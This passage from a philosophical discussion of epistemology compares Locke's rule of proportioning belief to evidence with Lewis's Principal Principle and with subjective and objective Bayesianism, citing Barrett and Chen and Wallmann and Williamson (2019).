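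Locke's argument from the love of truth assumes that a person's proofs are a guide to truth, so it does not close this gap. His religious argument addresses it, because a good God would not give people a faculty of judgment that usually misled them. Without that premise, a Lockean has to rely on the past success of careful inquiry, and therefore on induction, as Barrett and Chen do.

Lewis also needs something like Locke's rule, because his Principle applies only to reasonable credence functions. He suggests that these should obey the laws of probability, avoid dogmatism and favour worlds where the future resembles the past, but admits that these conditions are not enough to define reasonableness. Wallmann and Williamson (2019) argue that the Principal Principle causes trouble for subjective Bayesians, who allow people a wide choice of initial credences. They instead favour a form of objective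 Bayesianism, the modern position closest to Locke's rule, on which evidence settles much more of what a person should think.
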